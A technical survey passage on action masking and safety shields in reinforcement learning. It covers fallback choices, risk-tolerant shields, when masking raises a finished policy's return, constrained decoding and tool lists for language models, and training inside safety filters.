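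A post-shield checks only the action that the policy proposes, so it works even with a policy that nobody can modify. But it needs a fallback action, which can be a fixed action such as braking, a random choice from the permitted set, or the output of a separate fail-safe controller. Krasowski and colleagues note that a fail-safe controller may be the only feasible choice when there is no time to compute the whole permitted set. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the policy submit a ranking of actions, so that the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one.

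These choices lead to quite different behaviour. The robot at the junction went left, straight on and right with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With the left corridor blocked, it behaves as follows:

| Method | Straight on | Right, to the charger |
|---|---|---|
| Mask with renormalisation | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Random permitted action as fallback | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Charger as fixed fallback | 0.30 | 0.70 |
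| Next action in the policy's ranking | 0.80 | 0.20 |

All four methods prevent falls equally well, so safety gives no reason to prefer one of them.

Projection is for continuous actions. It executes the permitted action â closest to the proposed action a:

minimise dist(a, â) over â, subject to φ(s, â) = 1.

Suppose a car can steer between −10° and 10°, but only angles between −5° and 5° are currently safe. A proposal of 8° becomes 5°, while 3° stays as it is. Every unsafe proposal moves to the nearest safe angle, so the car steers at exactly 5° or −5° unusually often. Krasowski and colleagues also tried a continuous version of masking that scales the whole range down to the permitted one. It turns 8° into 4° and 3° into 1.5°, so it changes safe proposals too, and it requires both ranges to have the same centre.

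Projection requires a meaningful measure of distance between actions. Steering angles have one, but there is no obvious way to say whether going to the charger or taking the long corridor is "nearer" to taking the left corridor. The controller must also solve the minimisation problem before the next command is due. One common method uses a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from danger and limits how fast an action may reduce that margin. Such functions are hard to find when obstacles move. Another method searches for a sequence of actions that ends in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

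In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments with a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, all three approaches prevented every violation. Replacement, the simplest of the three, performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Two small control tasks are limited evidence, but the results suggest that choosing the nearest safe action is not automatically better.

A classical shield always allows at least one action if the system starts in the winning region and the model is correct. If either condition fails, there may be no safe action left, so the designer has to decide in advance what the system will do in that case. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, switch to a default policy. A drone might land. A projection method that searches for a sequence of actions can keep following the sequence it found at the previous step until it can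 find a new one. None of these responses restores the guarantee if the model was wrong.

### Shields that accept some risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to harm, however small the chance. For a drone in unpredictable wind, this may rule out flying at all. Risk-tolerant shields use a model with probabilities instead. Let η(s, a) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking action a in state s, assuming that every later action is as safe as possible. A delta-shield permits a if

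δ × η(s, a) ≤ min over b of η(s, b),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If the safest action carries a risk of 2%, a δ of 0.5 permits risks of up to 4%, and a δ of 1 permits only the safest action. Because the limit is a multiple of the smallest available risk, a delta-shield can still be very strict. The long corridor at the junction is free of risk, so no δ above zero would permit the left corridor, even if the robot fell only once in a million trips.

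The designer can also set an absolute limit. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares the two kinds using the probability of staying safe. If the best action in some state has a 75% chance of staying safe and the threshold is 0.6, an absolute limit permits actions that are at least 60% likely to stay safe. A relative limit permits anything down to 0.6 × 75% = 45%, so it is more lenient in states that are already dangerous. However, an absolute limit may permit no action in the worst states. In that case, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) permits the action closest to the limit, along with any others within a chosen margin of it.

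Neither kind of limit controls the total risk of a run. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps. At each step, action A is safe and action B has a 10% chance of disaster. The designer wants the chance of disaster over the whole run to be at most 10%. The shield permits B at every step because it calculates that taking B now and A from then on carries a risk of exactly 10%. But nothing makes the policy take A afterwards, and a policy that takes B all four times meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

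A shield with a memory could permit B only once. Könighofer and colleagues object that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict an agent because of past risks even when those risks caused no harm. However, any limit on total risk has to count past risks this way; otherwise the 10% limits only the risk of each step. *Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification* (2023) instead sets the threshold for single steps by calculating the worst that any policy could do under it. In the four-step example, a threshold that is the same at every step permits B either always or never, so this method would have to ban B. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Le Court, 2025) adds information to the state and obtains a strict guarantee both during and after training, provided that the probabilities relevant to safety are known. Heck and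 colleagues prove that a risk-tolerant shield cannot always be both safe and maximally permissive.

### From model to mask in practice

Until recently, using a shield took expertise in two fields because the software that computed shields did not connect easily to the software that trained policies. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that connects the two kinds of software.

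The user supplies a model of the task in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems, and a safety property such as the smallest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. For a horizon of h steps, the library computes the risk of every action in every state:

risk(s, a) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × (smallest achievable risk from s′ in the remaining h − 1 steps).

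The library computes the risk of each action in each state once, before training, and stores the results in a table. The user then chooses a threshold, say 0.05, which determines whether each action is allowed. During training, a translation function matches each observation to a state of the model, and the library passes that state's row of the table to the learning algorithm as an action mask. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the mask permits those with the lowest risk.

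Pranger and Könighofer tested the library on small grid worlds, whose PRISM models it writes automatically. In one, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. In another world, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to escape reliably.

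For other tasks, the user still has to write the model and the translation function, and a mistake in either can make the mask wrong. The library also lists every state explicitly, which limits it to small state spaces.

When no model is available, a program can try to learn the shield. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, build an approximate model from the agent's experience during training. Their shield permits untried actions so that the agent can explore. The shield greatly reduced harmful events but could not rule them out. Shperberg and colleagues store each catastrophic combination of state and action in a table and block it from then on, so each such mistake happens at most once, even across agents that share the table. They warn that errors in a shield can remove the best actions along with the dangerous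 ones.

### Unsafe actions and the policy's mistakes

The construction of a classical shield doesn't depend on the policy. The automaton comes from the safety requirement and the game comes from the model of the environment, so the same shield works for a weak policy, a strong one, or one that is still changing during training. Nobody has to understand the neural network to make it safe. Shperberg and colleagues' table is a partial exception, because it contains only mistakes that some agent has made.

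A shield corrects a policy's mistakes only when they are unsafe. If a policy keeps the water tank at a wasteful level that breaks no rule, the shield never intervenes. In the video game Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine and rescues divers, Alshiekh and colleagues used a shield to make the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and to stop it from surfacing too early without any divers. The shield prevented all violations of these rules, but the learner performed the same as without it.

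People who hand over their car keys usually know something about their own weaknesses. A shield blocks the same unsafe actions whatever the policy's weaknesses, and it allows safe actions even when they are poor choices. At the junction, it would block the left corridor whether the policy went there half the time or never. It would leave the charger open, although the robot goes there on a fifth of its trips and loses 5.1 points of return each time. To block the charger, a planner would need to know what the actions are worth and how often the policy chooses badly among them.

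## When masking a finished policy raises its return

Blocking the charger helps the delivery robot only if the robot does something better instead. For a finished policy, meaning one that has stopped learning, a formula gives the exact gain or loss. The formula does not apply to a policy that trains under the mask, because such a policy can adapt.

### The masking condition

The formula follows from the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for any two policies in the same task. Call the old policy π and the new one π′, and let V and A be the state values and advantages of the old policy. Suppose the robot follows π′ and records the following quantity at every step t:

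rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

This measures how much better the step went than the old policy's average from that state. If the robot weights each record by γᵗ and adds them all up, every V term cancels except the first. The sum is then the return of π′ minus V(s₀), and V(s₀) is the return of π. On average, each record equals the advantage of the action taken, so

return of π′ − return of π = E[Σ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ)] = 1/(1 − γ) × average of A(s, a).

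The average covers the states and actions that occur under π′, with later steps counting for less.

Now let π′ be the old policy with a mask. In state s, the mask removes a set of actions B that the old policy chose with total probability p, where p is below 1. Under the old policy the advantages of all actions average to zero, because V is itself the average of the action values. If the removed actions have a mean advantage of A_B, they contribute p × A_B to this average, so the remaining actions must contribute −p × A_B. The mask divides the probabilities of the remaining actions by 1 − p, which gives

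change in return = 1/(1 − γ) × average over s of [−p/(1 − p) × A_B(s)],

where the average is over the states that the masked policy visits.

Masking raises a policy's return if the removed actions are worse than the policy's average in the states where they are removed. This need not be true in every state, since gains in some can outweigh losses in others.

For the left corridor at the junction, the formula gives a gain of 0.5/0.5 × 2.03 = 2.03, which is the rise from 4.03 to 6.06. Because there is only one decision, the sum has a single term and the factor 1/(1 − γ) drops out.

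By the same reasoning, a post-shield with fallback action f produces a change of p × [A(f) − A_B] in each state, so the return rises only if the blocked actions are worse than the fallback. With the charger as fallback, the robot gains 0.5 × (−1.03 + 2.03) = 0.5.

### Removing the second-best action

Suppose a policy chooses among three actions worth 10, 6 and 0, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Its return is 6.2. A planner that removes one of the actions gets these results:

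| Action removed | Probability | Advantage | Change in return | New return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 0 | 0.3 | −6.2 | +2.66 | 8.86 |
| Worth 6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.05 | 6.25 |
| Worth 10 | 0.5 | +3.8 | −3.80 | 2.40 |

The action worth 6 is the second best of the three, but removing it still helps slightly because 6 is below the policy's average of 6.2. The same mask would harm a weaker policy. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the return is 4.2, and the mask lowers it to 3.75.

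The gain from removing an action also depends on which others the planner removes. Once the action worth 0 is gone, the policy averages 8.86, and removing the action worth 6 then adds 1.14, rather than the 0.05 it adds when removed alone. A planner therefore can't score each action separately and add up the gains.

A planner can safely mask the lowest-ranked actions. *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus) shows that a new policy improves on an old one if, in every state, the ratio of new to old probability never falls as the actions get better. A mask that removes only the worst actions meets this condition, because the ratio is 0 for the removed actions and 1/(1 − p) for the rest, where p is the total probability the old policy gave to the removed actions. The planner needs only the ranking of the actions, not their values.

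### Which states to average over

The formula averages over the states that the masked policy visits, which may differ from those in the old policy's records. Suppose a robot arrives at an office building with a parcel. Nine times in ten it leaves the parcel at reception, for a reward of 5, and otherwise it goes upstairs. Upstairs it is equally likely to pick the right office, for a reward of 12, or the wrong one, for a reward of 0. Going upstairs is therefore worth 6 on average, and the robot's expected return, ignoring discounting, is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 6 = 5.1.

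A planner with a faulty map masks both reception and the right office. Masking reception sends the robot upstairs every time, which raises its average return from 5.1 to 6, a gain of 0.9. Masking the right office loses 6 whenever the robot is upstairs, which is now every run. Together the masks change the return by 0.9 − 6 = −5.1, so the robot never earns anything. Estimating the change from the old records would give a gain of 0.9 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3, because the robot went upstairs in only a tenth of those runs.

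Kakade and Langford address this mismatch by mixing the old and new policies. If the new policy's average advantage over the states the old policy visits is positive, mixing in a small enough share of the new policy is guaranteed to raise the return. In this example, the best mixture uses the masked policy for about 3% of decisions and raises the return by only 0.004.

### Greedy policies and uncertain estimates

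A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value. If a mask removes that action, p is 1 and the formula no longer works. The policy simply moves to the next action in its ranking. Suppose it has these estimates:

| Action | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 5 |
| Second | 10 | 3 |
| Third | 8 | 9 |

Without a mask, the policy takes the first action and earns 5. Removing the first action lowers the return to 3, while removing the first two raises it to 9. Removing only the second changes nothing, since the policy never takes it. A planner that tried removals one at a time would find none that helped, and would leave the return 4 points below the best the policy could earn. Before masking the policy's top choice, even a poor one, the planner has to know that the action the policy takes instead will be better.

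The planner's estimates may be wrong too, especially if they come from the policy's past experience. Sarafian and colleagues point out that the standard error of an action's estimated value is proportional to 1/√(N × π(a | s)), where N is the number of visits to the state. After 1,000 visits, an action the policy chooses 50% of the time has been tried about 500 times and one it chooses 1% of the time about 10 times, so the second estimate's standard error is about seven times larger.

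Sarafian and colleagues also show that the error in the predicted improvement depends on (π′ − π)²/π for each action. If rewards are equally noisy for all actions, these terms add up to p/(1 − p) for a mask that removes actions the policy chooses with total probability p. The total is about 0.05 when p is 5% and 19 when p is 95%. A planner relying on the policy's own records can therefore mask rare actions at little risk, but it needs much better evidence to mask the actions the policy usually takes.

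### A shield with adjustable strength

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a post-shield that can change a finished policy's action probabilities gradually instead of removing actions. It is meant for requirements such as "keep returning to the charger", which no single action breaks.

The shield counts how often the robot has passed up a chance to move towards the charger. It multiplies this count by an enforcement parameter, adds the result to the probability of moving towards the charger, and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. If the parameter is 0.05 and the robot would move towards the charger with probability 0.02, then after ten missed chances the probability is (0.02 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.35. The shield also sets any probability at or below a small threshold to zero. The probabilities of the other moves shrink as the count grows, so eventually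 the robot has to move towards the charger. When it does, the count returns to zero.

Anand and colleagues prove that for any ε above zero, some choice of parameter and threshold keeps the loss of discounted return below ε. Discounting makes distant rewards almost worthless, so only a limited number of steps matter. During those steps the counts stay low enough that a very small parameter barely changes the probabilities.

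The theorem assumes that the policy gives every action some probability and that the robot can meet the requirement from every state. The second assumption means the shield never has to forbid an action outright. No such guarantee is possible for bans in general, since masking the best action in the three-action example lowers the return by 3.8.

A second theorem covers the average reward per step over an endless run. It also requires that the robot can get from any state to any other, and that the requirement has the form "visit these states again and again". The proof limits the average shift in the policy's action probabilities to

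½n²θ + nκ/(1 − m)²,

where n is the number of actions, θ the threshold and κ the enforcement parameter. The last quantity, m, is the highest probability below 1 with which the original policy misses a helpful move. The loss in average reward is at most a constant times this shift. For a robot with two actions that misses the helpful one 98% of the time, 1/(1 − m)² is 2,500. Keeping the shift below 0.01 would then require a κ of less than two in a million, at which the shield would hardly do anything.

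The operator therefore has to trade reward against the requirement. Anand and colleagues tested the shield on 383 randomly generated grids, where a robot had learned to collect rewards and the shield sent it to a target region. Stronger enforcement produced more visits and less reward, and the trade-off was steeper when the target was far from the rewards. Adding random moves to the policy instead of using the shield produced far fewer visits for a similar reward.

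### Language models and token masks

A language model can also be treated as a finished policy. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the model gives every token a probability. In constrained decoding, a program masks each token that could not lead to a valid output and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Developers often use this to make a model write JSON, a format with named fields that other software can read.

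The mask checks only whether a token can lead to a valid output, not how likely the model is to produce that output. Suppose a model must name a parcel's destination city, and the mask permits only Boston and New Delhi. Without the mask, the model writes "Boston" 10% of the time and starts with "New" the other 90%. After "New", it writes "York" 99% of the time and "Delhi" 1%. The unmasked probability of "New Delhi" is therefore 0.9%, which makes "Boston" about eleven times as likely.

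The mask still permits "New" because it can lead to "New Delhi". At the next step, the mask removes "York", leaving only "Delhi". The model now answers "New Delhi" 90% of the time.

In general, the masked probability of a valid output x is

p(x) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T),

where αₜ is the share of the model's probability that falls on permitted tokens at step t. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call this share the feasible mass. Different outputs have different products in the denominator, which is why the mask can reverse their order. Here the product is 1 for Boston and 0.01 for New Delhi.

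Dividing each valid output's probability by the total probability of all valid outputs would preserve their order and give Boston 92%. But Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) note in *The Format Tax* that sampling exactly from this distribution is intractable, so practical methods only approximate it.

The distortion doesn't necessarily make the model less accurate. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that a mask that permits the correct answer cannot lower its probability, provided the prompt and any preceding reasoning stay the same. The model is right 10% of the time with or without the mask if Boston is correct, but its accuracy rises from 0.9% to 90% if New Delhi is correct.

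The masking condition holds in the special case where only one output counts as correct and the mask permits it. Every removed token would have led to a wrong answer, so none can be better than average. This proof does not apply when the mask also restricts the reasoning, because many different texts can lead to the correct answer and the mask may remove the most useful ones.

### What output formats do to reasoning

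Reddy and colleagues give the example of a model that has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply in JSON with a single field for the answer. Under the mask it answers 27, the intermediate value of 2x − 1. When it first writes a draft without a mask, it gives the correct answer, 14.

They then tested six models on 500 competition mathematics problems. The first test used a plain prompt, the second asked for JSON without enforcing it, and the third added the mask. These are the percentages of correct answers for three of the models, with size in billions of parameters:

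| Model size | Plain prompt | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 |
| 7 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 |
| 14 | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 |

Across all six models, asking for JSON cost at most 5.2 points, while the mask cost a further 9 to 28.

Lee and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They tested six models with downloadable weights on mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats, including JSON. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by only another 1.6. Their largest Qwen model lost an average of 6.8 points when prompts asked for JSON and 12.7 when the mask was also on, even on the mathematics problems that Reddy and colleagues used.

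The studies probably disagree because Lee and colleagues' models could reason inside the structured output, whereas the format in Reddy and colleagues' example had space only for the answer. The scoring also differed, because Lee and colleagues tried to recover answers from badly formatted outputs and had another language model judge the mathematics, so that formatting errors would not count as reasoning errors.

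The masking formula shows that a mask can cause a large loss even when the actions it removes have a small average advantage, if those actions are most of what the policy does. Suppose a model starts by writing out its working 99% of the time, and a mask on the first token removes all of these openings. Then p/(1 − p) is 99. If accuracy falls from 71% to 48%, the removed openings had an average advantage of only about 0.2 percentage points. Their advantage was small because they made up nearly all of the policy's average.

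Rigid output formats may reduce accuracy most in small models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that models with fewer than 3 billion parameters may need to write down partial results, and that a format designed for other software has no suitable place for them. The model can then output valid JSON that contains a wrong answer.

One remedy is to let the model reason freely and mask only the final answer. Reddy and colleagues had models write an unmasked draft first, which raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 15.2% to 39.0%. On the competition problems, the largest model improved from 47.6% to 58.6%, still well below the 76.0% it scored with a plain prompt and no mask. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) keeps the reasoning and the answer in one response and switches the mask on when the model finishes reasoning. Switching it on too early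 cut performance on school mathematics by more than 30%, but made little difference on classification tasks, which need less reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven models, comparing masked and unmasked outputs with the same prompt and expected format. Accuracy was usually as high or higher with the mask. Some of the largest gains came from strict scoring. Gemma2-9B rose from 0% to 86.7% on school mathematics in JSON, but almost none of its unmasked outputs had the required format, so the 0% is weak evidence of its mathematical ability.

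Masks that included information about the answer gave more meaningful gains. In one task, the model has to join the last letters of four names, and the mask allows only answers with exactly four letters. In one example, the model's reasoning listed the letters a, a, d and y, but its answer was "aaday", which the mask corrected to "aady". The four-letter mask raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on the task from 53.6% to 71.0%, while a mask that enforced only the JSON format had not improved it.

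In the same study, a mask that removed good options lowered accuracy. Four models classified film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative". Restricting them to these two words changed almost nothing, presumably because they rarely wrote anything else. When the mask banned both words, leaving only alternatives such as "Good" and "Bad", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. The alternatives could express the same judgements, but the prompt had asked for the original labels, and the models' preferences among the alternatives were less reliable.

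Nguyen and colleagues also tried forcing models to begin their reasoning with "Let's think step by step". This generally helped, but it lowered one model's score by 6.6 points on a set of hard competition problems. Requiring a particular opening restricts a model much more than ruling out invalid answers does, and it is harder to know in advance whether the requirement excludes anything useful.

Newer models seem to handle formats better. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored no worse on average when prompts asked for a format, and sometimes improved. When a mask enforced the format, GPT-5.4 nano did well with JSON, but its mathematics score fell by 59.4 points with XML. None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so the losses they report may not apply to those models.

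### Shorter tool lists

A language model agent acts by calling tools, such as a calendar search or a database query. Developers choose which tools to list in its prompt, and shortening the list removes actions, much as a mask does. It also changes the text the model reads, which the masking formula does not cover. Listing a tool that the agent never calls can still make it less likely to call the right one.

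*From REST to MCP* (2025) cites earlier studies that reported performance losses of 7% to 85% as the number of tools grew. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that accuracy falls by 10 to 16 points when language models see 100 retrieved items instead of 10, even though the longer list almost always includes something relevant. It argues that long tool lists cause the same problem. Tool descriptions also take up space, and in one documented case 58 of them used about 55,000 tokens before the agent had read any request.

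A short list can leave out the tool the agent needs. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) compares a fixed list of five tools with lists whose length depends on the request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 93.1% of the time with the adaptive lists, which were usually shorter, and 87.1% of the time with the fixed list. On requests of medium difficulty, where the right tool was on the list but not in first place, it chose correctly 76.8% of the time with the adaptive lists and 60.9% with the fixed list.

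In a collection of 3,251 tools, the fixed list included the right tool more often than the adaptive lists did, for 64.7% of requests compared with 61.9%. But the fixed list never included it on the hardest requests, where the search program ranked the right tool between sixth and twentieth. The adaptive method searched further down the ranking and found it in 16.7% of these cases.

In *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu, 2026), a program works out which tool the task needs next and shows the agent only that one. In 2,448 runs with four models, 102 tasks and 100 tools, this used about 90% fewer tokens than listing every tool, and it succeeded as often as the best of the other methods that chose tools by their role in the task. Because the program chooses the tool and the model only has to use it correctly, the method depends on the program having information about what each tool requires and produces.

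Some restrictions are worth imposing even though they lower performance. In *InData*, Karthikeyan, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) studied agents that analyse sensitive data using 100 approved tools. The agents may not write their own code, because it could leak or damage the data. The strongest of the 15 models tested, gpt-oss-120b, answered 98.8% of easy questions correctly with code and 97.3% with tools. On hard questions, which often took more than 15 tool calls, its accuracy fell from 94.0% with code to 69.6% with tools. The accuracy of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B on hard questions fell from 46.9% to 7.5%.

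The comparison somewhat favours code because the researchers kept only questions on which programs written by several strong models agreed. On the easy questions, one model even scored higher with tools (69.4%) than when it wrote code (55.6%).

Karthikeyan and colleagues also varied the number of tools on the list. Smaller models did best with a short list of relevant tools, while larger models did best with all 100. A list short enough to help a small model may therefore leave out tools that a larger model would have used well.

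## What training under a mask does to learning

A mask applied during training determines what the policy experiences, and therefore what it can learn. The mask can affect how fast the policy learns, its final return, and how often it acts unsafely during training. Improving one of these doesn't guarantee improving the others.

### The masked gradient

A policy network usually gives each action a score z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

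π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

Policy-gradient training runs the policy, records the return Gₜ that followed each action, and adjusts the network's parameters in the direction

E[Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) Gₜ].

Actions followed by high returns become more likely. In an example from Huang and Ontañón, four actions have equal scores, and the policy takes the first one and receives a return of 1. The gradient with respect to the four scores is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), so the first score rises and the others fall.

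To mask the third action, the program replaces its score with a large negative number such as −10⁸, which makes its probability practically zero. The same experience now gives the gradient (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), so the third score doesn't change.

Huang and Ontañón proved that the update is still a proper policy gradient even though the mask comes from outside the network. The policy gradient theorem requires the action probabilities to be differentiable functions of the parameters. In any given state, the mask either leaves an action's score alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The update therefore follows the gradient of the masked policy's expected return. The proof does not cover how the network would behave without the mask.

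The program has to use the masked probabilities both to choose actions and to compute the update. In the harvesting game, Huang and Ontañón also tried using them only to choose actions. On the largest map, this version needed 49% of its training steps to solve the task, compared with 18% for the version that used them for both. A likely reason is that the unmasked gradient keeps changing the scores of actions that the mask prevented the program from trying.

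The mask also made rewards much easier to find. The masked program received its first reward within 0.08% of the training steps on every map, while the unmasked versions took between 0.4% and 3.4%. Penalties for invalid commands needed careful tuning even on the smallest map. A penalty of 0.01 led to the full return of 40, while a penalty of 0.1 led to a return of 30. With a penalty of 1, the program stopped issuing invalid commands but harvested nothing.

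### Losing actions before they are needed

Zabounidis and colleagues identified another problem with unmasked training, which they call valid action suppression. Suppose an agent in a dungeon must walk down a long corridor to a staircase, where the only useful action is to descend. Descending is impossible in the corridor, so every attempt wastes a step, and training lowers the action's score. The network uses the same parameters in every state, so the score also falls at the staircase, which the agent has not yet reached.

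Their analysis assumes that the score of action a in state s is

z_a(s) = φ(s) · w_a,

where φ(s) is a list of features that the network computes from the state and w_a is a list of weights for the action. When the action fails in one state, the update changes w_a in a way that lowers the score in every state with similar features. Let K be the total decrease at the staircase before the agent first gets there. If all n actions started out equally likely, then

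probability of descending at the staircase ≤ e⁻ᴷ / n.

With the 43 actions in Craftax, a K of 5.5 is enough to reduce the probability from 0.023 to below 0.0001. The decline slows because the policy tries the action less often, so the action fails less often.

In Craftax experiments without a mask, the agent's probability of descending where possible fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. In a smaller game, the probability of opening a door that blocked the way fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. With a mask, both probabilities stayed at roughly 0.5 or higher. Designers often add a bonus for random behaviour, which keeps rare actions from disappearing but also makes the agent waste more steps on invalid ones.

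The unmasked network recovered once it came across staircases often enough. Its final return in Craftax was nearly as high as the masked network's, so the mask mainly sped up learning there.

Masked networks don't learn which actions are valid, so Zabounidis and colleagues also trained them to predict validity. The strongest network's return rose from 45.6 to 48.8, but the two simpler networks did not improve. The strongest network still scored 43.2 when its own predictions replaced the true mask after training. Learning to predict validity requires correct labels during training, which a simulator can usually supply.

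### Exploring only reasonable actions

A planner can also mask actions that are possible but probably pointless. Suppose a reward requires five correct moves in a row. A learner that chooses at random among four actions succeeds about once in 1,024 tries. If the planner removes two wrong actions at every step, the learner succeeds about once in 32.

*A Synthesis of Automated Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient, Robust Decision-Making* (Leonetti, Iocchi and Stone, 2016) describes DARLING, an early system of this kind. A planner with a simple model lists every plan up to 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. It includes longer plans because the model treats all steps as equal, and the plan with the fewest steps may not be the best. It then discards plans that would still work with some steps removed, such as those that go in circles. In each state, the mask permits every action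 that at least one remaining plan takes there, and a reinforcement learner finds out which of these actions work best in practice.

On a grid of 400 cells, the restriction reduced the available moves from 1,526 to 106. Over the first five runs, the restricted learner's average return was about −100, compared with −2,250 for an unrestricted learner. The grid also contained a door that was always closed at first and was open increasingly often as training went on. From run 200, the best route led through the door. The restricted learner switched to that route at around run 400, but the unrestricted learner had not done so by run 800.

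The unrestricted learner could reach the door only by acting against its learned preference eight times in a row. Only a fifth of its moves were random, so each attempt had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of success. The planner prevented the restricted learner from turning back, so a single exploratory step led all the way to the door. The mask reduced how much exploration was needed and made the remaining exploration more effective.

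Leonetti and colleagues then tested DARLING in an office building. In a simulation, the unrestricted learner could not complete the first of three stages in 48 hours. DARLING completed all three in about 14 hours and found the best route in every stage of all ten trials. On a real robot, they compared DARLING with a planner that did not learn. One task was to find a person who was often out of the office. The planner alone failed most of the time, usually because it waited at a closed door. DARLING learned to go and ask a colleague who was reliably at his desk. Its advantage over unrestricted learning was speed, while its final performance was better than that of planning alone.

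Human experts can supply the restriction themselves. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, build masks from rules of thumb. If a rule recommends the action h(s), the mask permits only actions close to it:

|h(s) − a| ≤ M.

If the rule recommends ordering 50 units of stock and M is 10, the policy may order between 40 and 60. If M were zero, the policy would have to follow the rule.

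Masks based on such rules led to considerably better policies than training without them in a car factory's paint shop, where the aim was to reorder cars so that the colour changed less often. In another task, the policy had to limit peaks in electricity use but could switch equipment off only a few times. It never learned to do this without a mask, presumably because an untrained policy wastes its few chances. Masking improved final performance in both tasks. Stappert and colleagues also found that enforcing a suboptimal rule can worsen the result. In the stock example, if the best order were 75 units, the policy could never find it. A mask that enforces only provably optimal actions avoids this problem, but experts usually know such actions for just a few states.

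### Training inside a safety filter

Robots need protection during training as well as afterwards. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. During training, a safety filter corrected unsafe commands, and the learner received a penalty for each correction. Every training run began in a state from which the filter could keep the drone safe. For comparison, they trained other policies without the filter, some with penalties for breaking the limits and some without. After training, all the policies discussed below flew with the filter on.

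| | No filter, no penalty | No filter, best penalty | Filter in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final return (maximum 250) | 200.2 | 210.3 | 214.1 |
| Training steps that broke a limit | 82.8% | 67.0% | 0.22% |
| Computing time per training step | 2.3 ms | 2.8 ms | 11.6 ms |

The clearest gain was in safety during training. Final return was only about 4 points higher than with the best penalty, while results within each group varied by about 14. The drone passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than under standard training, but each step took about five times as long to compute, so the total computing time was probably about twice as high. The extra computing time would matter much less on a physical drone, where the flying itself takes time.

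The researchers also trained policies in a more realistic simulator and flew them on a real drone. The best filtered policy averaged a return of 316 out of 375. Policies trained without the filter averaged 312 with a penalty and 264 without one, so a well-chosen penalty provided most of the gain in final return.

The filter made a larger difference to final performance in a competitive task. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), two four-legged robots raced for each other's touchdown line on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The paper's method, Safety to Competence, first trains a filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains a policy to win the game with the filter on, and keeps the filter on after training.

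They compared it with four methods that learn safety and the task together. One ends a training run at the first violation, one penalises violations, and two set a budget for them. Wu and colleagues tested each method both as it was and with the same filter added after training, which made eight rivals in all. They also tested a second version of the game with one attacker and one defender. These are the percentages of games won and of games without a safety violation for some of the methods:

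| Method | Won, equal roles | Safe, equal roles | Won, attack and defence | Safe, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to Competence | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| Ending runs at a violation | 56.0 | 84.2 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| The same, filter added later | 51.3 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 69.1 |
| Adaptive violation budget | 37.2 | 69.1 | 63.0 | 67.6 |
| The same, filter added later | 44.6 | 91.5 | 49.5 | 75.7 |

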